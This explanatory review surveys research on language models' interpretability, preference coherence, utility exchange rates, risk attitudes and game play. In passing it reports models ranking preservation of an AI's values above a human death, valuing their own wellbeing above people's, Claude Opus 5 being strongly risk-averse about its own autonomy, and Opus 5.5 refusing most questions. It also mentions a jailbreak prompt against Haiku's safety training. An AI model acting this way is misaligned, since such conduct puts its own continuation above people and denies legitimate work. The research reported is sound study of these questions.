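Larger models also have more active parts to keep track of. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons, or about 14,000 for each piece of text. The largest needed only 21.5 per cent, but that was about 286,000 neurons, which form about 41 billion pairs that might interact.

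That helps explain why people disagree so widely about progress. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to and still know very little about what those neurons do together.

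### Why naming the parts does not predict the decision

Nikankin and colleagues could classify nearly all the important neurons in their arithmetic study by rule, but how strongly those neurons supported the correct answer differed only slightly between the problems the model got right and those it got wrong. A list of the rules therefore doesn't show which problems the model will get wrong. Predicting that requires adding up the neurons' contributions for each problem, which is roughly what running the model does.

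Decisions are even harder to predict when several mechanisms compete. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths in almost every prompt they examined. One prompt, designed to get round Haiku's safety training, activated some features that promoted compliance and others that promoted refusal. Identifying both sets explains why the model might comply or refuse, but predicting which it will do requires knowing their exact strengths on that prompt.

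Researchers also base their descriptions on texts they have examined, while people most want warning about situations nobody has tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters welcomes the neuron findings but notes that this research began partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. A neuron that does one thing in ordinary text may behave differently in an unusual conversation, just as KataGo misjudged rings of stones it had almost never seen.

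Researchers have already correctly predicted how particular components behave. For example, swapping one table entry for another changed the model's output from 1995 to 1998, as expected. Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on questions of roughly that scope. Lindsey writes that the team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole networks, and towards catching misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning and finding its cause.

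## Whether language models have consistent preferences

Most outsiders can't inspect a commercial language model's activations, but they can ask it to make thousands of choices between outcomes and check whether those choices are consistent. This tests whether the model has coherent preferences, which is the sense of "rational" that the expected-utility theorem makes precise. In this research, a model "prefers" one outcome to another if it picks that outcome more often, whether or not it has feelings.

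### A utility for every outcome

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind for *Utility Engineering*. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", with instructions to answer in one letter. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the two options to cancel out any tendency to pick A.

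Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program selected which ones to ask about, concentrating on pairs that looked close in value and outcomes it had seldom compared. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of an outcome varies randomly from one question to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

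P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives the chance of choosing x over y as Φ(1 ÷ √2), or about 76 per cent. Suppose also that y beats a third outcome, z, equally often. If z has the same standard deviation, its mean must be −1, and the formula predicts that x will beat z about 92 per cent of the time. If the language model chose z over x half the time, the formula would fit badly. A good fit is therefore evidence of consistent preferences, because the formula has to account for choices among more than a hundred thousand possible pairs using only a thousand numbers (a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome).

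Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became larger and more capable, the fit improved and cycles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. But three outcomes drawn at random are often far apart in value, and even a crude ranking that puts an asteroid strike below a kayak and a kayak below $500,000 will avoid a cycle. The low rate shows that the large models have a ranking, but it is weaker evidence of how consistently they rank outcomes of similar value.

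More capable models also came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility. A good Thurstonian fit doesn't guarantee this, because it spaces outcomes by how reliably the model chooses between them and involves no gambles. The researchers found a similar trend when they left the probabilities unstated, for example by comparing a Democratic win in the 2028 US presidential election with wins by individual candidates. That version tests the model's beliefs as well as its preferences, because the model has to supply the probabilities.

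The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is far more than chance when there are many options, though the utilities don't explain a sizeable minority of the choices.

*Utility Engineering* found some evidence against textbook rationality in how GPT-4o chooses between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. The model's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to, and larger models fitted such curves better. On a hyperbolic curve, the present value of a sum n months away is the sum divided by 1 + kn. If k is 0.1, $1,500 in ten months is worth $750 now, so the chooser takes $1,000 today. If both payments are delayed by another twenty months, the $1,500 is worth $375 now and the $1,000 is worth $333. The chooser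 then plans to wait for the $1,500, but changes its mind when the $1,000 becomes available. An exponential curve never produces such reversals. The experiment always compared a delayed sum with money now, so the reversal is inferred from the curve and was not observed.

### How a slight leaning becomes a high price

The finding that drew most attention concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They never found these rates by asking GPT-4o to name a price. For each country they fitted a curve of the form

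U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, then worked out which numbers gave equal utilities.

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. A rate of ten to one requires a difference in b of only 2.3 times a. If a is 0.2, so that utility rises slowly with the number of lives, that difference is 0.46. If every standard deviation is also 1, the formula for choices predicts that the model would pick the favoured country's lives over an equal number of the other's about 63 per cent of the time. These values of a and σ are invented, but they show that a modest preference in each choice can produce a shocking exchange rate when utility rises slowly with the number of lives.

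Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether GPT-4o would still favour some countries' people over others if it did not have to choose between them. They used the same 11 countries as the original study, compared every pair in both orders and repeated each comparison three times. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o showed preferences similar to those in the original study. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

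This is strong evidence against describing GPT-4o as openly ranking nationalities. It is weaker evidence about the rest of *Utility Engineering*, because Khan and colleagues offered the neutral option in only one model and only for lives in different countries, not for kayaks, elections or asteroid strikes. Training may also have taught GPT-4o to answer "no preference" to any question about the worth of nationalities, whatever it does when it has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny such preferences if asked outright. Which measurement matters depends on whether the system can decline to choose, as a chatbot discussing the worth of human lives can but a program allocating the last seat on a rescue flight cannot.

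The defenders also answer the complaint that forced choices can't express indifference. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000, and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting choices held back from the fitting. On this interpretation, the leanings between countries are what remains after averaging has removed the effect of indifference.

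Both sides leave open whether "no preference" means indifference or a preferential gap, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Adding a small bonus to one option would help to settle this. If GPT-4o is indifferent between saving 100 people in one country and 100 in another, it should prefer saving 101 in either country to saving 100 in the other. If it still answers "no preference", its ranking is incomplete, and a utility function misdescribes that ranking however well it fits the forced choices.

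Khan and colleagues found instability in simpler tasks too. In a survey of values given to five leading models, they reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries' average answers. *Utility Engineering*, by contrast, reports utilities that hardly changed with the language, spelling, wording or labels of the question. Averaging probably explains much of the difference. Each fitted utility draws on many comparisons in both orders, which cancels errors that would distort a single answer to a survey or a user's question.

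### Making one option better

It is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices and treat any misfit as noise. A harder test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new options. For example, if a model picks A over B, it should also pick an improved version of A over B.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built such a test from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. For each outcome, they identified the feature that made it worth choosing and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions. They told the model to vary quality, for example by turning a poor generator into an excellent one, and not simply to add more generators. Human reviewers picked out 35 of these seven-step "ladders" for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked whether every step was an improvement, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

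The researchers compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder outcome over one alternative as the outcome improved. A curve passes if it never falls. Ajayi and colleagues give this example of one that passes:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

The curve would fail if the fifth number were 0.48 instead of 0.65, because the model would have chosen the fifth version slightly less often than the fourth. The percentages below are the shares of curves that passed. They cover the models that were tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

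| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 60.0 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning greatly helped all three GPT-5.4 models but had little effect on two of the others, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

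When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the step intended to be better 99 per cent of the time, even without reasoning. The inconsistencies arose when it compared each step with something else.

Some of the failure may come from the strictness of the test, because with 20 answers per step, a single changed answer can make a curve fall. Suppose a chooser's true probabilities are exactly those of the passing curve above, and each answer is an independent draw. Its preferences are perfectly ordered, but its observed curve would dip somewhere by chance about 60 per cent of the time. It would therefore score around 40 per cent, roughly the same as GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

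That calculation overstates the noise in the actual experiment. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a model's repeated answers to the same question would mostly be identical, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Chance therefore matters mainly near the point where a model switches from the alternative to the ladder outcome. The two are almost equally likely there, so a rounding difference on a busy server can change the answer. The researchers define two checks that could separate chance dips from real ones, a resampling test and a count of statistically significant reversals, but report no results for either, so readers cannot tell from the published figures what share of the failures is noise.

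The test is also stricter than the theory it examines. After a fall from 0.95 to 0.90, the model still prefers both versions to the alternative, so there is no cycle for a dealer to exploit. Such falls are also consistent with the Thurstonian formula. Suppose the alternative has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A fourth step with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 beats it 92 per cent of the time. A fifth step with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 beats it only 78 per cent of the time, so the curve falls although the mean utility rises. A contradiction requires the curve to cross the halfway mark in the wrong direction, so that the model prefers the fourth version to the alternative, the alternative to the fifth and the fifth to the fourth.

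The test is lenient towards a model that picks the asteroid-free option at every step, because the resulting flat line passes without showing any sensitivity to the improvements. This matters for the ranking of models. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was notably flat, and it had the lowest share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, at 58 per cent. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Mini's pass rate by 20 points but lowered its share of significant trends from 82 to 70 per cent. Reasoning may have made the preferences better ordered, or it may have made the choices more one-sided, so that improving the outcome changed the answer less often.

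Forced choices are a further difficulty because a model with a preferential gap between the ladder outcome and the alternative might pick either at each step without contradicting any of its preferences. Pass rates were lowest on subjects where people disagree about values. With reasoning, they averaged 89 per cent for outcomes about life and species, and 39 per cent for personal freedom. But only four ladders were about life and species and three about personal freedom, so these averages could change a good deal with other examples.

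The ladders do show that the models' preferences have a direction. For about 95 per cent of ladders, knowing which step the model had been offered significantly improved predictions of choices the researchers had held back. A utility function is therefore a useful summary of these models' choices, though a poor guide to whether a particular small improvement will change a particular answer.

### The same choice in a different task

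Deployed models usually make value judgements in the course of another task, such as writing an essay or a news article, and are rarely asked directly which state of the world they prefer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same pairs of outcomes in five settings: the bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The model reasoned about the choice within the task, then chose A or B. This measures consistency, or whether a model keeps the same preferences across settings, whereas counting preference cycles measures coherence within one setting.

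The overall ranking of 50 outcomes changed little between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Broad differences held in every setting, such as saving a life ranking above receiving money. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. Outcomes involving animal welfare, human life and the model's own preservation were among the least stable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a person's death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video blog and for none in the other three settings.

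Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across settings than the outcomes' ranks did. Trhlik and colleagues calculated the rate for each pair of outcomes by dividing one utility by the other, and the largest ratio across settings was typically 2.47 times the smallest. They set the utility of "no change" to zero, so the ratio is very sensitive to small shifts in utility when the outcome in the denominator is worth little. This probably explains some of the extreme cases, where the ratio changed more than a hundredfold. The sensitivity matters less for large stakes, but even then the amount of money equivalent to a human life nearly doubled from one setting to another.

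A separate experiment on 15 countries compared the effect of changing the task with that of rewording the prompt. The researchers asked models which country was more democratic, had better "vibes" and so on. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for changing the temperature. Relative to its own average, each of the five models favoured richer countries more when answering the bare question and poorer ones more when writing a video blog. The bare question therefore also skews the choices, although earlier studies had treated it as neutral.

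Mazeika and colleagues had found little change when they put their questions after long software-engineering records. But those records were unrelated to the choice, whereas a school essay is written to satisfy a reader. A person might also argue differently for a teacher than for an online audience without having changed their mind. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in preference from changes in the model's prediction of what the user wants. The cause matters little to someone who relies on the output, because either way a safety test that asks questions on their own may not predict what the model writes in an article.

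Of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, was the least. Greater capability did not make the models more consistent, though five models are too few to establish a trend. A stronger model may be better at adapting its answers to the task.

### Preferences as incentives

A model's rankings can be coherent without affecting anything except its answers to questions about rankings. Someone who had memorised a restaurant guide could rank a thousand restaurants consistently without wanting to eat at any of them. *Utility Engineering* reports that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggests that this is because their training text overlaps. We would expect the same similarity if the models had learned what people commonly say is better.

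Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred, which bears on how effectively they pursue goals. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which describes an experiment of the same design, reports sensible preferences, such as elephants over cockroaches, and disturbing ones, such as atheists and Muslims over Christians.

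The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two pieces was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties. This is indistinguishable from chance (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6).

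The same models could easily do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the same worthy cause and added a plain instruction to try hard, the piece written with the instruction beat the one written without it 76.8 per cent of the time. When they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", the "world-class" piece won 61.2 per cent of the time. The instruction to try hard lengthened incident reports by about 66 words on average, compared with about two words for a preferred outcome.

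These comparisons rule out several simple explanations. The judges could detect differences in quality, and the models were capable of writing better essays. Larger gaps in utility did not improve the essays, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. The models also took account of the sponsor, since attaching a harmful cause made their essays worse. Those essays won only 40.5 per cent of the time against versions with no stated cause. An agent that wanted the preferred outcome, believed the offer and could easily raise its chance of winning should have done so.

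The result has two other possible explanations, however. A model may not believe that a sponsor will save a thousand lives because of its essay. Developers also train assistants to do good work for everyone, so a model could have preferences and still work equally hard on each essay, just as a translator can take equal care over every client's documents and still have favourite clients. The poorer work for harmful causes could also be a trained response to harmful requests, unrelated to the model's utilities. The experiment shows that one cannot infer motivation from a coherent ranking. It doesn't show that the models have no goals, and Zhou and Ackerman, who left out the newest and most expensive models, say that goals might appear in other settings.

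### What the preferences do predict

The best evidence that measured preferences predict models' behaviour comes from the advice they give. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) measured how five leading models ranked various entities, using two independent methods that agreed closely. Simulated users then asked the models for help, and the models were not told to act on their preferences. All five gave donation advice that matched their rankings, and all five refused more often to recommend donations to entities they ranked lower.

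The models' preferences had no consistent effect on their performance. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate when the question involved an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. Slama and colleagues also found no effect on complex tasks that the models carried out as agents. Together with the competition experiment, these results suggest that preferences mainly affect tasks that ask a model to evaluate something, and have little influence on how well it does a job. But advice is a large part of what people use these systems for, and a small preference that affects which charities a model recommends could redirect a lot of money if millions of people ask.

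Even a model's choices between outcomes may not predict what it chooses when another player is involved. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard questionnaires from economics and psychology with their choices in strategic games. In the questionnaires, every model's answers gave heavy weight to environmental outcomes. The weights estimated from the games were much lower, both for environmental outcomes and for the other player's payoff. Someone who used the questionnaires to predict how a model would negotiate would overestimate its generosity.

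Researchers can instead infer a model's preferences from its decisions in the job in question. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would decide, then find the penalties for each kind of mistake that best explain its decisions. For example, suppose a model that plans deliveries avoids the town road whenever it puts the chance of roadworks above 20 per cent. It is acting as if getting stuck were four times as bad as making an unnecessary detour, because the expected losses are equal at 20 per cent (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Richens and Everitt studied the reverse inference, in which an observer who knows the goal works out the beliefs.

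The method has to assume that the model chooses roughly what is best by its own estimates. Armstrong and Mindermann said that nobody can avoid an assumption of this kind, but a user can check its consequences. If the model avoids the town road when its estimate is 20 per cent on one morning and takes it when its estimate is 60 per cent on another, with the same parcels and deadlines, no single ratio of costs explains both decisions.

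## Whether language models maximise expected value

A gamble's expected value is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of 20 tokens or nothing has an expected value of 10 tokens. An explicit optimiser programmed to maximise expected tokens takes this gamble whenever the sure alternative is less than 10, however the offer is worded. People don't choose this way, and early language models didn't either, but many newer models do in simple gambles.

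Under the expected-utility theorem, a rational chooser can prefer a sure 8 to a gamble that averages 10, so departing from expected value is not irrational in itself. Accepting the 8 under one wording of the choice and refusing it under another is harder to defend.

### Human biases, retested

Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 classic test cases from psychology, and it made several human-like errors, according to Kraishan's review, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026). *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) used utility theory to map models' biases. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) cites that work among the evidence that no single stable utility function describes these models. Kraishan also describes how training changed models' biases. One team found that intuitive biases of earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, while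 another found that training a model to follow instructions could introduce new ones.

Kraishan retested six biases on seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 30 test cases came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models for 30 biases. Each case describes a manager's decision in two versions, one of which adds something that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number. The model answers on a 7- or 11-point scale. The score is the average shift between the two versions divided by the length of the scale, and it is positive if the shift is in the direction people's answers usually move. If the average answer on an 11-point scale moves from option 5 to option 6.6, the score is 1.6 ÷ 10, or 0.16.

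| Bias | What sways people | Models' average score | Reliable across test cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number | +0.16 | Yes |
| Framing | Wording that stresses gains or losses | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | Losses, more than equal gains | −0.59 | No |
| Confirmation | Evidence that fits an existing belief | −0.14 | No |
| Escalation | An earlier commitment | −0.07 | No |
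| Availability | Examples that come easily to mind | −0.04 | No |

Recent models therefore still show anchoring. The framing effect has reversed, but it is still a bias because the answer depends on the wording. An auditor who checked only for the human pattern would miss it. The other results are much less certain because each rests on five test cases, although loss aversion, confirmation and escalation tended in the opposite direction to the human bias in all seven models.

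The loss-aversion score, the largest number in the table, may reflect correct arithmetic rather than an error. Kraishan suggests that a chooser who maximised expected value would produce the same reversal on these cases.

Longer reasoning did not reduce the biases. Reasoning models showed slightly larger biases than comparable models without reasoning, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's biases stayed the same size as its reasoning ranged from none to an average of 620 tokens (pieces of text). Asking models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced the anchoring effect in all five cases, but only by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth.

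### How a switching point becomes a certainty equivalent

Mikaelson and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measured attitudes to risk more directly. In their basic test, a model chooses between a sure amount of play-money tokens and a gamble with even odds of paying 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount varies from 5 to 15 in whole tokens, and the model faces each choice 50 times.

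As the sure amount rises, the model should at some point switch from the gamble to the sure thing. The researchers fit a curve to its choices,

P(sure) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where x is the sure amount and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. The curve crosses 50 per cent at x = −a ÷ b. This is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model finds exactly as good as the gamble. Suppose a model accepts 7 tokens in 10 per cent of trials, 8 tokens in half and 9 tokens in 90 per cent. Its certainty equivalent is 8, so it will give up an average of 2 tokens to avoid the risk.

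A risk-neutral chooser, which cares only about the average payoff, has a certainty equivalent of 10 but can score 9.5 on this test. It prefers the gamble to 9 tokens and prefers 11 tokens to the gamble, but at 10 the two are equally good and either answer is correct. Many of the newer models take the sure 10, so they switch somewhere between 9 and 10. Because the test has no offers in that gap, the fitted curve places the switching point in the middle. The 95 per cent interval for these models, 9.02 to 9.98, covers almost exactly the same gap. A model that took the gamble at 10 would score about 10.5 and be equally risk-neutral. The test also can't distinguish a risk-neutral model from a slightly cautious one whose true switching point is 9.2.

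### Stability across model generations

Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish stability from consistency. A stable model gives the same answer when someone repeats a question or trivially rewords it. A consistent model shows the same attitude to risk when the stakes, the beneficiary or the setting change. Stability is almost always desirable, but consistency may not be, since a sensible adviser might take more risks with a game than with a pension.

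To measure stability, the researchers changed the order of the options, the answer format, and whether they presented the eleven offers together or one at a time. They rewrote the instructions in 37 ways, including as legal prose, as a recipe and in the style of a crime novel. They also added single sentences, some plainly irrelevant ("It is a Tuesday") and some that might influence a model's answer, such as a warning that a financial adviser would review it.

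The first test covered fifteen OpenAI models from five generations and used only the simpler variations. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 would accept a certain payoff almost a quarter below the gamble's average, while GPT-5.6 showed no detectable risk aversion. With a few exceptions, the models' answers also varied less with each generation. Scores for the smaller versions changed less steadily. The mini models went from 7.23 to 10.02 in a single generation, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of the risk-neutral score.

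The researchers then ran the wider set of variations on four leading models. The figures below are spreads in tokens, so a lower number means a more stable model. The first row is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the question stays the same. The other rows show the largest difference each kind of change produced, excluding the most variable fifth of the rewordings and added sentences.

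| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same question) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers together or apart | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

The paper describes Claude Opus 5 as the most stable of the four models, but the paper's figures show that it was the least stable. Its switching point moved by almost a token and a half depending on whether the offers were presented together. For the other three models, a spread of zero means that the switching point always fell between the same two offers. The offers are a whole token apart, so a small change in attitude could go unnoticed.

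### Why the newer models are steadier

Models became more stable and more risk-neutral at the same time, and Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both changes have the same cause. A model that calculates 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 and compares the result with the sure amount will get the same answer whether the choice is written as legal prose or as a recipe. On this view, stability is a by-product of the method and is weak evidence of any lasting attitude to risk.

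Early models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the offers together or explained their thinking before answering. The hypothesis predicts this, because both conditions make expected value easier to calculate.

The second kind comes from realistic scenarios in which models were cautious. If calculation produces stability, answers that depart from expected value should be less stable. This was true where the bad outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. In three such scenarios, changes to the prompt moved the switching point by 15 to 24 per cent of the range. But where the bad outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing, the switching point moved by only 1 to 6 per cent, although the models were just as far from maximising expected value. Like maximising expected value, "never risk closing the bridge" is a rule that gives the same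 answer under every wording, so stability seems to come from following any single clear rule.

The third kind of evidence led to a further revision. The researchers compared older and newer models from seven families, and used two other language models to classify 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Most of these replies did not contain the missing or wrong calculations that would be expected if older models had deviated because they couldn't do the sum. All but three of the models stated an expected value in at least 93 per cent of their deviations. Arithmetic mistakes explained at most 11 per cent of any model's deviations in the GLM family, and at most 5 per cent in the other families. Several older models calculated the expected value but then based their choice on the story instead.

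Newer models mostly follow expected value. Among GPT replies that followed it, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. These replies do not prove how the models chose, because a written explanation may not describe the computation behind an answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 showed. But they are consistent with the models' choices, since in four of the seven families the newer model treated nearly every scenario like a bare gamble with the same numbers.

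### Higher stakes and other people's money

Mikaelson and colleagues varied the stakes to test whether GPT-5.6 Sol maximises expected value as a general policy, as its near-perfect record on the 20-token gamble might suggest. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, at even odds, and the expected value rose in steps from $10 to $10 million. The prompt included the expected value, so the model didn't need to calculate it.

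GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8 per cent of the expected value for certainty at $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 per cent at $10 and about 15 per cent at $10 million, so they would accept a sure $8.5 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 per cent. Two weaker models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 per cent of expected value throughout.

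The stability test could not have revealed this, because it varied only the wording of one gamble at one stake. On that gamble, a model that maximises expected value at all stakes gives the same answers as one that does so only when the stakes are low. Someone who tried GPT-5.6 Sol with $1,000 and then gave it a pension fund to manage would find it more cautious than it was in the trial.

The beneficiary mattered to some models too. The researchers repeated the token gamble and told the model that it was choosing for itself, for a human or for another AI system. Five of the nine models were more cautious on a person's behalf than on their own:

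| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

These models may be applying what they have learned about people, who tend to avoid risk. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored both the beneficiary and statements that the tokens would determine how much computing power a system received or how much money a person received. Eight of the nine models reacted to at least one such statement, nearly always by becoming more cautious.

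Claude Opus 5 departed furthest from the general trend. It was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, most of all in those about its own autonomy and influence. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option did. More capable models therefore do not always come closer to maximising expected value, and developers' training choices probably matter a good deal. A University of Florida report from October 2026 describes related work in which models' attitudes to risk changed significantly after training on human feedback.

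Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, found more consistency than these results might suggest. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, they had six models steer a drone in wind, assign urgency levels to patients and choose investments. The models first rated how risky the situation was and then decided what to do, which separates failing to recognise a danger from accepting it. Five of the six kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. This would happen by chance only about once in 2,400 times, even allowing for the choice of which model to leave out. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments.

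These findings are compatible with models' sensitivity to stakes, because the most cautious model can remain the most cautious even if every model becomes more cautious as stakes rise. A buyer can use such a ranking to choose between models, but not to predict how much risk the chosen model will accept in a new job. Even the ranking can fail, as it did with Grok 4.

### Guessing what other players will guess

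In a game, the value of a choice depends on what the other players do. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a game in which everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Suppose the fraction is two-thirds. If the others pick at random, they will average about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others all pick 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own number.

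The researchers described the opponents from earlier experiments with people and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. The targets in this table are half and two-thirds of the students' average guess.

| | Half the average | Two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students' average guess | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| Target | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 |
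| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Every model guessed lower than the students, which Alekseenko and colleagues interpret as more sophisticated play. But the students didn't play the equilibrium of 0, so the best reply to them was higher. Llama 4 Maverick came closest to the equilibrium and was furthest from the target in both versions. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* concludes that models often lose because they play "too smart". That explanation fits Llama, and most of the models to some degree when the fraction was two-thirds, but the two GPT models guessed too high when it was one half. The guesses are also harder to interpret because the prompt told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, which a model could reasonably have taken as an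 instruction to guess like a student.

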